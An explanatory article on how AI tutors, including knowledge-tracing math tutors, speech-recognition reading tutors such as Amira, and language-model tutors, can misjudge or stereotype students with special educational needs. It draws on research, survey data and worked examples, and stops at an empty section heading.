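# AI tutoring and students with special educational needs: bias, over-automation and human oversight

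## How AI tutors work and how they can fail disabled students

An AI tutor is software that adapts instruction, practice or feedback to one student. Older tutors use rules and statistics to pick the next exercise based on a student's record of right and wrong answers. Newer ones use language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own. ChatGPT runs on such a model, as does Khanmigo, the tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy. Both kinds of tutor are used by students who read, type, speak or pay attention differently from the students the developers had in mind.

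Special educational needs (SEN) arise from a disability or learning difficulty and call for teaching or support beyond what most students get. The OECD working paper *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support students with special education needs* (2025) sorts them into three broad groups. Learning disabilities include dyslexia (reading), dysgraphia (writing) and dyscalculia (number). Physical impairments affect hearing, sight, speech or movement. The paper classes autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) as mental disorders, though many people with either prefer to call themselves neurodivergent, meaning that they pay attention, learn or communicate differently from most people. A student can belong to more than one group, and the same diagnosis can range from mild to severe.

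US sources use the term "students with disabilities", and US schools record these students' support in one of two documents. A student who needs specially designed teaching gets an individualized education program (IEP), a legally binding plan that sets goals, services and accommodations. A student who needs only accommodations gets a 504 plan. An accommodation, such as extra time or a recording of the text, changes how a student learns or takes a test without changing the expected standard. More than seven million US children receive services under the main federal special education law, according to *Short on Resources, Special Educators are using AI* (King, 2026), and the specialists who should provide those services are in short supply. This shortage is a large part of software's appeal.

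### The tutoring loop

Every AI tutor repeatedly takes in a student's response, estimates what the student knows, chooses what comes next, and reports to the teacher.

Callum, an invented student, is ten and dyslexic and has known his times tables for a year. His AI tutor sets him a problem: four boxes hold six eggs each, so how many eggs are there? He is still reading when the time limit runs out, and the software records a wrong answer. In the next problem, five bags hold three apples each. He misses the word "each", adds the numbers, and types 8, which is also marked wrong.

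Now the tutor has to turn two wrong answers into an estimate. A common method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, keeps one probability per skill, *p*, for the chance that the student has mastered it. Three other numbers go with it. The slip rate *s* is the chance that a student who knows the skill answers wrongly anyway. The guess rate *g* is the chance that a student who doesn't know it answers correctly. The learning rate *t* is the chance of picking the skill up during any one exercise. After a wrong answer the new estimate is

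*p′* = *p·s* / (*p·s* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*))

and the software then adds *t*(1 − *p′*), for what the student may have learned from the attempt.

Suppose the tutor starts with an estimated 70% chance that Callum knows multiplication, and uses a slip rate of 10%, a guess rate of 20% and a learning rate of 10%. One wrong answer lowers the estimate to 30%, and a second lowers it to 15%. But a slip rate of 10% describes children who read the question without trouble. If Callum misreads or runs out of time on four word problems in ten, his slip rate is 40%, and the same two answers should lower the estimate only to 58% and then 47%. The standard form of the method uses the same slip rate for every student on a given skill.

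If the tutor moves students back to easier work whenever its estimate of their knowledge falls below 40%, it will move Callum back, although with the right slip rate he would have stayed where he was. On Friday his teacher opens the dashboard, sees multiplication in red next to his name, and plans a lesson on something he already knows. If the easier exercises are bare sums such as 4 × 6, he will get them right and move up again, until the next set of word problems sends him back.

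A tutor that runs on a language model follows the same loop, but less of it is visible. The student's response is a typed or spoken message. The tutor's estimate of what the student knows may exist only in how the model handles the conversation so far, so there may be no slip rate for anyone to look up and correct. The next step is whatever explanation or question the model writes.

People can step in at any of these points, or at none. Human oversight means arrangements that let a person understand, check, correct or stop what the software does. For example, Callum's teacher might read the two questions he got wrong and overrule the demotion. Over-automation means letting software make decisions about a student that a person should make, or should at least be able to see and change. Even when oversight is formally in place, it can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a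 machine's output without enough checking. A teacher with thirty students who sees a red mark on a screen has little reason to suspect that it reflects a problem with reading.

### Four routes to harm

An AI tutor can harm disabled students when it is trained on too little data about them, when its measures reflect a student's disability rather than what the student has learned, when a disability label triggers a stereotype, or when nobody reviews its decisions.

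AI tutors learn from examples, few of which come from disabled students. A reading tutor trained on typical voices, for instance, may mark words wrong that a child with a speech impairment read correctly. Training text has similar gaps, though they are harder to see. Tali Otmani (2026), in *L'intelligence artificielle générative et la marginalisation des savoirs minoritaires dans l'enseignement supérieur*, argues that developers tend to design for a "universal user" who is young, able-bodied, Western and fluent in a dominant language, and that unbalanced training text then hides minority perspectives. The argument is conceptual, and measuring how much of a training corpus disabled people wrote would be hard because few texts state whether their author has a disability. A corpus can also contain plenty of writing about dyslexia, in clinical manuals and advice to parents, but almost nothing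 by dyslexic ten-year-olds working through a fractions problem, which is what a tutor would need.

Callum had a different problem. His tutor was meant to measure multiplication but partly measured reading. The same kind of error occurs when a tutor treats slow typing as a sign that a student doesn't know the answer. In Getting Smart's *Responsible Inference Engines*, the former charter-school superintendent Eric Tucker asks developers to separate skills statistically, so that a reading disability does not lower a student's scores in other skills. More data alone won't achieve this, because even if a developer added ten thousand dyslexic students to the training set, a 40-second limit would still cut them off mid-sentence. The developer has to change the measure, by removing the limit or reading the question aloud, or give the software a way to identify which students need a different slip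 rate.

When a student or teacher tells an AI tutor about a diagnosis to get an accommodation, the tutor can also end up offering the student less. The language model may respond to what its training text associates with the diagnosis rather than to what the student can do. For example, a student who mentions autism while asking for help with algebra might get a shorter answer that leaves out the reasoning.

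Any of these errors does more damage when it goes unnoticed, as when a tutor drops a student two levels overnight and the teacher never finds out. Teachers are poorly placed to catch such errors. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports surveys by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties nonprofit, in which only 17% of teachers said they had been trained to monitor and check AI systems, and 14% said they had been trained in what to do when a tool seems to give wrong or biased results. Another 24% said that AI had appeared automatically in a tool they already used. In the same surveys, 23% said that in the past school year an AI system at their school had failed to work as described, treated students unfairly or damaged the community's trust.

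### Why disability is harder to audit than sex or race

The simplest audit of an AI tutor compares its error rates between groups. This is easy for sex, because each group is about half the class and the school has the information on file. US schools also record race at enrolment, though the categories are crude. Comparing by disability is harder, for several reasons that make each other worse.

The first difficulty is that a test may include too few disabled students to measure a tutor's error rate for them accurately. A vendor might test its tutor on 1,000 students, of whom 500 are girls and ten are deaf. If the tutor misjudges 100 of the girls, the vendor can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate for girls is between about 17% and 24%. If it misjudges two of the ten deaf students, the observed rate is also 20%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so the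 tutor could be very good or useless for deaf students. High overall accuracy doesn't rule out a high error rate for a small group either. If 5% of students are dyslexic and a tutor is wrong about half of them and only 4% of everyone else, it is still right about 94% of students.

Pooling all disabled students makes the sample larger but the results less meaningful. A tutor could suit students with ADHD because its exercises are short and fail blind students because its diagrams have no descriptions, yet its pooled result could look average. Even students with the same diagnosis can differ widely, because severity varies and, according to the OECD paper, conditions often occur together.

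To check whether an AI tutor fails disabled students, an auditor needs to know which students have disabilities. US privacy law protects the records that show whether a student has an IEP and why, and a software company may have no lawful or practical way to match them to its logs. Families also have reasons to keep this information private, and disabled students may be especially uneasy about sharing it. In the CDT surveys, 60% of students with an IEP or 504 plan said they were concerned about student privacy, compared with 42% of other students.

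Some disabled students have no record to match because nobody has diagnosed them. According to King, autism and learning disabilities are hard to identify because students mask their difficulties, the same condition looks different from child to child, and histories are incomplete. Past diagnoses also reflect biases about who gets identified, and software trained on them can repeat those biases. In an audit, undiagnosed students count as non-disabled, so the tutor's errors on them raise the comparison group's error rate and make the gap between the groups look smaller than it is.

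*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Based Interventions for Students with Learning Disabilities*, a 2025 systematic review in the journal *Brain Sciences*, criticizes many studies of mixed classes for not reporting separate results for students with learning disabilities, which can hide both benefits and risks.

Researchers can easily avoid some of these problems with language models by sending a model the same request twice, once with the words "has dyslexia" added, and comparing the answers. No student has to disclose anything, and researchers can repeat the test thousands of times. The test is good for detecting stereotypes, but it would not have caught Callum's problem, because a simulated student doesn't run out of time reading the question.

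### How many disabled students and special education teachers use AI

Most of the US figures in circulation come from the CDT surveys. Laird and colleagues surveyed 1,030 high-school students, 806 teachers and 1,018 parents online between June and August 2025, using quotas and weights to match the national population. Among the 394 students with an IEP or 504 plan, 73% had held back-and-forth conversations with AI, compared with 63% of the 632 students without one. The gap was wider for students who did so at least once a week, at 50% compared with 30%. If these were simple random samples, a ten-point difference between groups of this size would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

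However, the question covered conversations with a chatbot anywhere and for any purpose, not just schoolwork, and 42% of all students in the survey said that they or a friend had used AI as a friend or companion. *Prioritizing Students with Disabilities in AI Policy* (2026), a brief from the Educating All Learners Alliance, a US coalition, nevertheless reports the question's result as the share of students with disabilities who use AI for "school-related tasks". Getting Smart's article describes the use as "coursework". The survey's closest question to tutoring was for all students, 64% of whom said that they or a friend had used AI for tutoring or feedback on specific subjects. That doesn't give a rate for disabled students, or for individual students, because it includes use by friends.

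The survey found that 57% of 275 licensed special education teachers had used AI to help develop IEPs or 504 plans in the 2024–25 school year, up from 39% of 378 the year before. Some of that rise may come from a change in the question's wording. The earlier survey asked about "ChatGPT or another generative AI platform" and about IEPs alone, while the later one asked about AI in general and, for part of the sample, included 504 plans. Michigan Public (2026) was still citing the 57% in May 2026. The figure covers only paperwork, so it doesn't show how many of these teachers had their students use an AI tutor.

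AI use in schools has changed since the summer of 2025, so the 2025 percentages are probably now too low for some places and too high for others. Four in five US students now use AI for schoolwork, according to Stanford AI Index figures reported in September 2026 in *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026), though that figure covers all students, not specifically those with special educational needs. In the same month, the two largest US school districts moved to restrict AI. New York City effectively banned most student-facing AI up to eighth grade, and Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for its roughly 378,000 students (Hendrix, Mills Rodrigo and Karpas, 2026, *Across the US, School Districts Wrestle With Classroom AI Policy*).

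### What the 2025 review rated

Both later texts pair the 73% with a second statistic, which has changed even more in the retelling. In the Getting Smart article, Tucker cites a 2025 systematic review and reports that 0% of AI tools have a low risk of algorithmic bias. Algorithmic bias means that software works worse for some groups than for others, so the sentence reads as a finding that every AI tool for learning-disabled students may discriminate.

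Tucker co-founded the Educating All Learners Alliance and took the claim from its brief. The brief said that none of 11 major AI interventions was at low risk "for bias", without the word "algorithmic", and attributed the worst ratings to a lack of randomized trials. This suggests that the brief meant bias in the research, because a lack of randomized trials is a research flaw and has no bearing on whether software is fair.

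The *Brain Sciences* review rated studies for "risk of bias", the chance that the way a study was set up produced a wrong answer about whether the treatment works. These ratings do not measure whether a tutor treats students fairly. The reviewers used two standard checklists, covering issues such as confounding, the selection of participants, missing data and how researchers measured outcomes. The most common faults were a lack of randomization, participants or assessors who knew who was getting the treatment, and, in several studies, no control group.

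The "0%" is correct, but the other percentages add up to 110%. The reviewers count seven studies at moderate risk, three at high and one at serious, and report these as 70%, 30% and 10%. They apparently divided each count by ten, the number of independent experiments behind the eleven studies.

All 11 studies in the review reported positive results, which the reviewers call statistically improbable, and they suspect that studies with disappointing results were never published. One study had only six children, and another contributed a single dyslexic student. The most encouraging evidence comes from Sweden, where eight-year-olds practised arithmetic with an adaptive program for ten minutes a lesson over six weeks. The effect was 0.80 standard deviations across all 1,006 children and 1.63 among the 246 who had scored in the lowest quarter beforehand. If that held up elsewhere, tutors could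 do the most good for the students this section is about. However, *Inclusive Education with AI* (Fitas, 2025), a survey of a wider literature, describes the effects for students with disabilities as often modest, with little evidence that they last.

Schools that ask vendors for better evidence will mostly not get it. The curriculum reviewer EdReports looked at ten providers that had added AI features to their teaching materials, and only one could supply third-party evidence that those features improved results for any students (Apfel, 2026, *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works*).

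## Reading tutors that mishear children

A reading tutor is an AI tutor for children who are learning to read aloud. The child reads an on-screen story into a microphone, and the software marks each word, helps with the hard ones and sends the teacher a report. This depends on speech recognition, software that turns speech into text or matches it to expected words.

Amira, one of the most widely used reading tutors in the United States, grew out of a research project at Carnegie Mellon University. By November 2025 its maker, Amira Learning, had statewide contracts in ten states, according to Schwartz's *AI Tutors Are Now Common in Early Reading Instruction* (2025). Some states buy it specifically for struggling readers. The Iowa Department of Education (2025) announced $400,000 of Amira licences for students in the second and third tiers of school support, which are for children who need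 more than ordinary class teaching.

### How a voice becomes a reading level

Callum's tutor only had to compare a typed answer with the right one, but a reading tutor must first transcribe the child's speech. *KIRA* (2026) describes a fairly typical reading screener. A speech recognizer transcribes the reading, and the software aligns the transcript with the passage by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. Words found only in the passage count as missing, and words found only in the transcript count as extra. When a missing word and an extra word are adjacent, the software treats them as one misread word.

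A child who can't yet pronounce *r* might read "The rabbit sat in the mud" aloud as "The wabbit sat in the mud". The child has read every word correctly, but if the speech recognizer transcribes "wabbit" as "habit", the software marks "rabbit" as misread. This error is called a false rejection. The opposite error, a false acceptance, occurs when the software marks a misread word as correct.

KIRA has a partial safeguard. In a separate analysis of individual speech sounds, it sets a word aside if the recognizer picked up less than 60% of the word's sounds, so that a bad microphone doesn't count against the reader. But this doesn't help a child who says "wabbit" for "rabbit", because the recognizer hears the word clearly, with only one sound different.

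Amira Learning takes another approach. According to its *Delivering Equity* (2026), the software starts from the printed words and looks for signs that the child failed to decode them, rather than transcribing speech. The people who label its training recordings are told not to mark a stable speech pattern, such as *w* for *r* in younger readers, as a reading error, so if that works as intended, Amira should accept "wabbit" for "rabbit".

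The software then divides the number of correct words by the minutes taken to get words correct per minute, a standard measure of reading fluency. According to Amira Learning's *Amira Tutor/Tutora User Manual* (2026), Amira combines this figure with accuracy into a single reading score on a grade-level scale, where 2.4 means the fourth month of second grade. The score sets the difficulty of the texts, and the child chooses from five stories at that level. Amira also uses these sessions to update a red, yellow and green chart of skills for the teacher. Its assessment also produces a dyslexia risk score, and a report lists children who score 30 or more as at risk.

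### Two children, one passage

Nora and Sam are invented second-graders. Each reads the same 100-word passage in one minute and misreads five words, so a careful listener would give both of them 95 words correct per minute. The software catches all five of each child's mistakes, but it also marks two of Nora's correct words and 15 of Sam's as wrong. Sam's count is higher because Sam has an articulation disorder, a difficulty in producing particular speech sounds. Nora scores 93 and Sam scores 80. If the program moves children to easier texts when they score below 85, it moves Sam but not Nora.

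Easier texts won't help Sam move back up, because the software rejects about 16% of the words he reads correctly, whatever the book. Even a flawless reading at the same pace would score only 84. Callum moved back up whenever his tutor gave him bare sums, but Sam stays down, and to his teacher he looks like a child who can't manage even the easy books. Real programs use many passages rather than one, which evens out chance errors but not errors that recur every time a child says *r*.

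Sam's numbers are invented, but they are in line with a Dutch measurement. *An ASR-based tutor for learning to read* (Bai, Tejedor-García and colleagues, 2023) compared three recognizers with a human annotator on 8,263 words that first-graders had read to the tutor at home during the pandemic. The recognizers rejected 12% to 18% of the words the children had read correctly. About half of the words they marked wrong were in fact correct. When the tutor marks a word wrong in its accuracy exercises, the child has to try again, up to three times, and a child with an articulation disorder will probably say it the same way each time. The researchers warn that false rejections frustrate children and make the tutor less credible.

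The recognizer that caught the most mistakes also rejected the most correct words. It caught 87% of the misread words and rejected 18% of the correct ones, while the tutor's original recognizer, trained on adult speech, caught 57% and rejected 12%. A developer can often shift this balance by making the software stricter or more lenient, but the change helps some disabled children and disadvantages others. A strict setting penalizes Sam, while a lenient one lets a dyslexic child read "house" for "horse" uncorrected, so neither the child nor the teacher learns of the mistake.

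Some speech recognizers overcount children's reading errors, while others undercount them. *Reading Miscue Detection in Primary School through Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) found that one recognizer reported 1.87 times as many errors as Dutch children had made, while another reported only 0.58 times as many. Automated scoring does not always disadvantage disabled speakers. *Use of Automated Scoring in Spoken Language Assessments*, a small study of people taking an English test, found that automated scoring tended to give speakers with speech or hearing impairments higher scores than human raters did.

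### What the usual accuracy figures leave out

Most research on speech recognition reports the word error rate instead of false rejections. The word error rate is the number of words the recognizer substitutes, deletes or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. It compares the transcript with what the child actually said, including mistakes, so it measures the accuracy of the transcript and only indirectly the fairness of the marking.

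*Prompting Whisper for Improved Verbatim Transcription and End-to-end Miscue Detection* (Smith, Yee and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading word error rate can be. The Apple researchers used recordings of 367 children aged five to nine and of 616 adults who had Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. As a baseline, they scored a method that ignores the audio and returns the printed text. Because the readers made few mistakes, its word error rate was 6.5% for the children and 4.9% for the adults. A medium-sized version of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recognizer, had rates of 9.7% and 27.4%. A tutor that ignored the audio would therefore have scored better than Whisper on this measure while missing every reading error.

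Agreement with human scorers has the same weakness. Amira Learning reports 96.9% agreement in a spring 2026 study of 1,827 readings in Texas, covering more than 301,000 words. If those children read 95% of the words correctly, a program that accepted every word would have agreed with the scorers 95% of the time. The overall figure could also hide a small group of children whom the software judges badly. For example, if it misjudged a fifth of the words read by 2% of children and about 2.8% of the words read by everyone else, overall agreement would still be about 96.9%.

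The company's tables break down its results by gender, race, family income, home language and whether the child is learning English, and the differences are small. None of the tables covers disability, although the summary beneath them lists "exceptionality", a US school term that includes disability, among the groups analysed.

### Error rates for adults, children and disabled speakers

Speech recognition is much less accurate for children than for adults. Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen (2025), in *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children*, cite word error rates under 2% for adults reading aloud in LibriSpeech, a standard test set, and about 40% for children in CSLU Kids, a collection of children's speech. In their own tests on CSLU Kids, Whisper's word error rate fell from 85% in kindergarten to 38% in first grade and 18% in fourth. Kindergarten and first grade are when schools most want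 help listening to children read.

Other researchers find a much smaller gap. In a 2026 article, *Automatic Speech Recognition for Intelligibility Assessment in Children With Dysarthria*, Choi, Moya-Galé and colleagues put the accuracy of leading systems at about 99% for adults and 91% for typically developing children. In the 2024 Dutch comparison, Whisper got 9.8% of children's words wrong and 6.7% of adults'. The gap depends on the children's age, the background noise and the reading material, so a vendor's single figure for "children" doesn't mean much.

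Dysarthria is slurred or slow speech caused by poor control of the speech muscles. *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (Goller, Fraser and Graßl, 2026) reports that it affects up to 78% of children with cerebral palsy and can cut speech recognition accuracy to 50–60%. Choi and colleagues played recordings of 20 children with dysarthria to 168 adults and ran the same recordings through five speech recognizers. For four of the five, the children whom the software transcribed badly were largely those the adults found hard to understand. This is useful to speech therapists, who want a quick measure of how intelligible a child is, but it is a problem for a reading tutor, whose score should reflect how well the child reads and not how clearly the child speaks.

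Speech recognizers also do very badly with children who have speech sound disorders. In *Finding My Voice* (2025), a version of Whisper had a word error rate of 84% on recordings of these children, partly because the recordings consist of strings of words rather than sentences. Software that rebuilt the children's speech with more standard pronunciation before transcription reduced the rate to 49%. A reading tutor could not safely use this method, because it might also correct genuine misreadings.

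*End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) reports more speech recognition errors for autistic children with more severe symptoms, both in children up to age eight and in older ones. The recordings were of conversations, so the result may not hold when these children read aloud.

None of these studies gives a separate error rate for dyslexic children. The nearest evidence concerns readers who make many mistakes. Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Transcribing Children's Speech*, tested a version of Whisper trained further on Dutch children. The model got 5.5% of words wrong on clean recordings and 70.4% wrong on noisy recordings from the same Dutch tutoring project that Bai and colleagues worked on. The children in the noisy recordings were still learning to read and made an error in about half of the items. Most of those items were single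 words, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from reading errors, noise or lack of context, all of which would be present when a dyslexic child practises word lists in a busy classroom.

Accuracy on single words matters because tests for reading difficulties often use word lists, including made-up words that a child can't guess. Bai and colleagues measured their recognizers' agreement with the human annotator on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The recognizers scored 0.45 to 0.56 on sentences but only 0.20 to 0.33 on isolated words. People also find isolated words hard to judge. When five teachers marked 300 of them, all five agreed on 82%.

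### What fine-tuning has achieved

Fine-tuning means training an existing recognizer further on recordings of the people who will use it. Results vary with the speakers and the recordings. *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026) reports that fine-tuning roughly halved the error rate for readers under ten in a reading app for Bambara, a language of Mali. *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech*, a second 2026 paper from the Dutch group (Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues), found a larger improvement on clean recordings.

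| Speakers | Word error rate before | After fine-tuning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 5–9, English sentences | 9.7% | 8.9% | Smith and colleagues |
| Adults with atypical speech, English sentences | 27.4% | 14.9% | Smith and colleagues |
| Children aged 7–11, Dutch, clean recordings | 16.7% | 5.1% | Lathouwers and colleagues |
| Children under 10, Bambara | 56% | 29% | *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* |
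| Autistic children, spontaneous speech (2019) | 31% | 26% | Choi and colleagues |
| US kindergartners, after training on a different children's collection | 85% | 63% | Singh and colleagues |
| US first-graders, after the same training | 38% | 46% | Singh and colleagues |

The first-graders' error rate went up because the extra training used a different collection of children's speech, and every older grade in that test got worse too. A vendor that fine-tunes on one group of children can't assume others will benefit. Testing can also miss the children most at risk. The Bambara app's error rate was by far the highest for children under ten, but every child in the reported classroom trials was ten or older.

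Smith and colleagues got the most useful result for a reading tutor by giving their fine-tuned recognizer the printed text along with the audio. This lowered the word error rate further, to 4.0% for the children and 5.8% for the adults with atypical speech. The recognizer rejected only about 1% of the words the children read correctly, and about 2% for the adults. If that carried over to children like Sam, his problem would largely disappear. But the printed text also biased the recognizer towards the expected word, and it caught only about half of the cases in which a reader substituted one word for another. Without fine-tuning or the printed text, Whisper caught about 90% of these substitutions but rejected many more correct words. The reported figure is 35% of the children's correct words, which is hard to reconcile with an overall error rate below 10%. The discrepancy may come from differences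 in how the two measures treat things like punctuation.

A tutor could also pass its doubtful cases to a person. In *Transcribing Children's Speech*, Lathouwers and colleagues accepted a recording automatically only when the transcript matched the printed text exactly. At least 98% of the recordings accepted this way were correct. But the method accepted only 42% of the clean recordings and 18% of the noisy ones, leaving a person to listen to the rest.

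### Rescoring, and who does it

Amira also relies on teachers to correct its mishearing. The company's manual answers a question about speech impediments by citing 96% agreement with human experts. But *Rescoring Passages in Amira for Students with Articulation Challenges*, a two-page Amira Learning guidance sheet on Oklahoma's state website, acknowledges that Amira can misscore these students and asks teachers to rescore the affected passages. Teachers can open a reading, compare the recording with the transcript and correct the marks.

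Rescoring corrects the score for that passage but doesn't teach the software how the child speaks. Amira Learning says it pools teachers' corrections to retrain its models from time to time, and that the software does not learn from individual students as they read. If Sam's teacher restores credit for 15 words on Monday, the software can reject the same words on Tuesday.

Whether Sam benefits from later retraining depends on how many other children in the pool speak as he does. Swapping *w* for *r* is common and consistent, so a model can learn to allow for it. Dysarthria is much harder for a model to learn because the same child may say the same word differently each time. Some corrections may never reach the pool. According to the manual, the company uses student data to improve its models only with the school district's consent, and districts can opt out.

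Choi and colleagues cite research in which speech recognizers that adapt to one speaker outperform general ones, especially on severely dysarthric speech. A school product that did this would need enough recordings of each child, and a stored model of a child's voice might be hard to reconcile with Amira Learning's promise never to create voiceprints.

For now, teachers have to do the checking. Amira Learning recommends about 30 minutes of reading a week for each child, so a class of 25 produces more than 12 hours of audio, which is more than any teacher can listen to. Checking one minute per child would take about half an hour, which is feasible but takes time from other work. The guidance sheet doesn't suggest how many passages to check or who should check them.

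A teacher who checks selectively also needs a reason to suspect a particular reading. Amira can warn administrators about "suspicious audio" in a report that the company's staff have to set up, but a clear recording of a child saying "wabbit" isn't suspicious. A six-year-old who is told he got a word wrong will probably believe it. The best clue may be that a child reads well to the teacher but badly to the software, which the teacher will notice only if she still hears the child read. Automation bias makes her less likely to check.

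This weakens one of Amira Learning's arguments for the fairness of its software. In *Delivering Equity*, the company reasons that if Amira misheard English learners or other student groups, teachers would correct those students' scores more often, and it reports that correction rates are statistically equivalent. But correction rates count only the errors teachers noticed, so they would also look equal if teachers rarely checked the scores.

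Privacy protections can also limit human oversight. Jacobson (2026) reported in *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* that the school district of Las Cruces, New Mexico, told parents in August 2026 that it had disabled Amira's recording feature. Parents in the state had objected to the storage of children's voices. Their concern is reasonable, but without a recording a teacher has nothing to check the software's marks against. Las Cruces also offered a paper test and announced that it would stop using Amira for tutoring.

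The publisher HMH, which supplies Amira to schools, announced a keyboard-only version of the assessment for students with speech or language disabilities in *Support equitable access for all with Amira assessment accommodations* (2025). It tests spelling, vocabulary, comprehension and awareness of speech sounds. Removing the microphone prevents false rejections, but the keyboard version can't measure how fluently a child reads aloud. It mainly helps children whose difficulties the school already knows about, because Amira Learning recommends in its accommodation guidance that other students try the standard assessment first. A child with an undiagnosed speech disorder will therefore normally start with the spoken version.

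### Evidence that reading tutors help

There is still some evidence that reading tutors work. The review site Evidence for ESSA, on its page *Amira*, accepts two evaluations of the program and rates the evidence as moderate. In one, researchers randomly assigned 178 struggling readers in grades 1 to 4 to use the program or to read silently for 20 to 25 minutes a day. After seven months, those using the program scored 0.64 standard deviations higher on a standard reading test, enough to lift an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 74th. The site calls the program tested "Amira (formerly The Reading Tutor)", and the design matches a 2013 article on the Carnegie Mellon software. The trial is therefore probably weak evidence about the speech recognition in today's product. Silent reading is also a weak comparison for children who struggle to read.

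The other, much larger evaluation is recent. It matched 15,424 kindergartners and first-graders in a Texas district on their earlier scores and backgrounds, and compared those who used Amira in 2024–25 with those who didn't. Users finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead in kindergarten and 0.06 ahead in first grade. Matching can't rule out other differences between the groups, such as more enthusiastic teachers. The site's average effect across the two evaluations is 0.15 standard deviations, equivalent to moving a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

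Schwartz notes that most other research on Amira compares students who used it a lot with students who used it a little. This design could be especially misleading about disabled children. A child may give up because the software keeps interrupting, and will then count as a light user rather than as someone the program failed to help. Light use is also the norm: Jacobson reports that in a Utah evaluation, only 249 of 8,036 first- to third-graders at risk of falling behind (about 3%) used Amira for the recommended time.

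The evidence most specific to disability comes from Dysolve, an AI program for students with reading disabilities that adapts exercises in hearing and handling the sounds within words. A 2025 randomized trial led by Henry May of the University of Delaware found that it improved the reading scores of elementary and middle school students. Schwartz's article doesn't give the size of the effect, so it can't be compared with Amira's. The result suggests that adaptive software can help students with reading disabilities, but it isn't evidence that software can fairly judge those students when they read aloud.

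A program could raise the class average while holding back the few children it mishears. Evidence for ESSA's summaries of the two Amira evaluations give no separate results for children with speech impairments or dyslexia. Schools could start checking for themselves, because Amira lets districts upload disability as an optional field in student records and lets administrators filter scores and usage by it. Someone would still have to listen to a sample of the recordings to tell whether a child reads poorly or the software mishears them.

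## Explanations pitched to a disability label

Neither Callum's tutor nor Sam's reading program had any record of a disability. Adding one can help, because a tutor that has Callum's dyslexia on file can read questions aloud and drop the time limit. But a tutor built on a language model may also respond to the word "dyslexic" by changing what it teaches. Researchers have tested for this by giving language models a disability label and almost no other information.

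Most later audits build on the experiments in *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024). The researchers instructed each model to act as a helpful teacher who personalizes lessons, then named one characteristic of the student, such as "neurodivergent", "physically disabled" or "low-income". They used 27 characteristics in six categories: race or ethnicity, sex, disability, religion, national origin and income. They did not give the models the student's test scores or earlier work.

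### Choosing an explanation and writing one

In the ranking task, the model picked the most suitable explanation for the student from several ready-made ones. These covered the same subject at different levels of difficulty and appeared in random order. Its instructions were to use its own estimate of the student's abilities and to answer with a letter and no reasoning.

The largest set of explanations covered 3,555 stories from News in Levels, a site for English learners that publishes each story in three versions. Another came from a series of *Wired* videos in which experts explain 26 subjects at five levels, from child to fellow expert. GPT-4o wrote two more sets. The last set, MATH-50, contained competition mathematics problems with solutions, also at five levels.

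In the generation task, the model wrote its own explanations for the student on 207 subjects, including sports, economics and immigration. The main models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, and some experiments also included six others.

For the ranking task, the researchers calculated a mean choice value for each model *m* and student description *s*:

MCV(*m*, *s*) = the average, over all subjects, of the level that *m* chose for *s*

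On the news stories, this measure runs from 1 (always the easiest version) to 3. The generation task uses mean grade level, the average of three readability formulas that estimate the US school grade a reader needs to understand a text. One of them, Flesch-Kincaid, is 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

To put different experiments on one scale, they then normalized the results within each category. If *F* is either of the two averages above, the normalized score is

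*Z*(*m*, *s*) = (*F*(*m*, *s*) − mean of *F* in the category) / (standard deviation of *F* in the category)

Two scores summarize *Z*. Mean absolute bias (MAB) is the average size of *Z* in a category, ignoring its sign. Maximum difference bias (MDB) is the highest *Z* minus the lowest.

Suppose a model chose these average levels for four descriptions on the news stories (the numbers are invented):

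| Student described as | Mean choice value | *Z* |
|---|---|---|
| able-bodied | 2.0 | −1.26 |
| neurotypical | 2.1 | −0.63 |
| physically disabled | 2.3 | +0.63 |
| neurodivergent | 2.4 | +1.26 |

The mean is 2.2 and the standard deviation about 0.16. The MAB is 0.95 and the MDB is 2.53.

### Harder texts when choosing, simpler ones when writing

The invented numbers follow the direction of a real result. When GPT-4o chose among the news stories, it gave "physically disabled" and "neurodivergent" students harder versions than "able-bodied" and "neurotypical" ones, and it did much the same with the mathematics problems. Gemini and Llama also went against the usual stereotype when choosing. But when the models wrote their own explanations, all three wrote simpler ones for disabled students.

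The generation task is probably the better guide to how the models rate these students' ability. As a check, Weissburg and colleagues also described students as "beginner", "average" and "expert", expecting the difficulty of the texts to rise in that order. It did in the generation task, but in the ranking task many models gave "expert" students easier texts than expected, which the researchers set aside as a special case. If a model picks easy texts for experts, its picks are a poor measure of the ability it assumes, and picking harder texts for disabled students may not mean that it rates them highly.

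Explanations that are too hard or too easy can still harm a student's learning. Weissburg and colleagues cite research showing that students learn best at a particular level of difficulty. A student may be unable to follow a text that is two levels too hard. If the text is two levels too easy, the student understands it but never encounters the harder idea, and the tutor collects no evidence that the student could have managed it.

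A teacher would also struggle to notice that an explanation is too simple. Callum's red mark appeared on a dashboard, but a simplified explanation is clear, friendly and usually correct, and neither he nor his teacher would see the fuller one that another student got.

Some simplification could be a legitimate accommodation if the mathematics stays the same. A dyslexic student, for example, may well prefer short sentences. Simplification is much harder to defend for a "physically disabled" student, because using a wheelchair does not affect someone's ability to read long sentences.

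### Why the bias scores can't rank the categories

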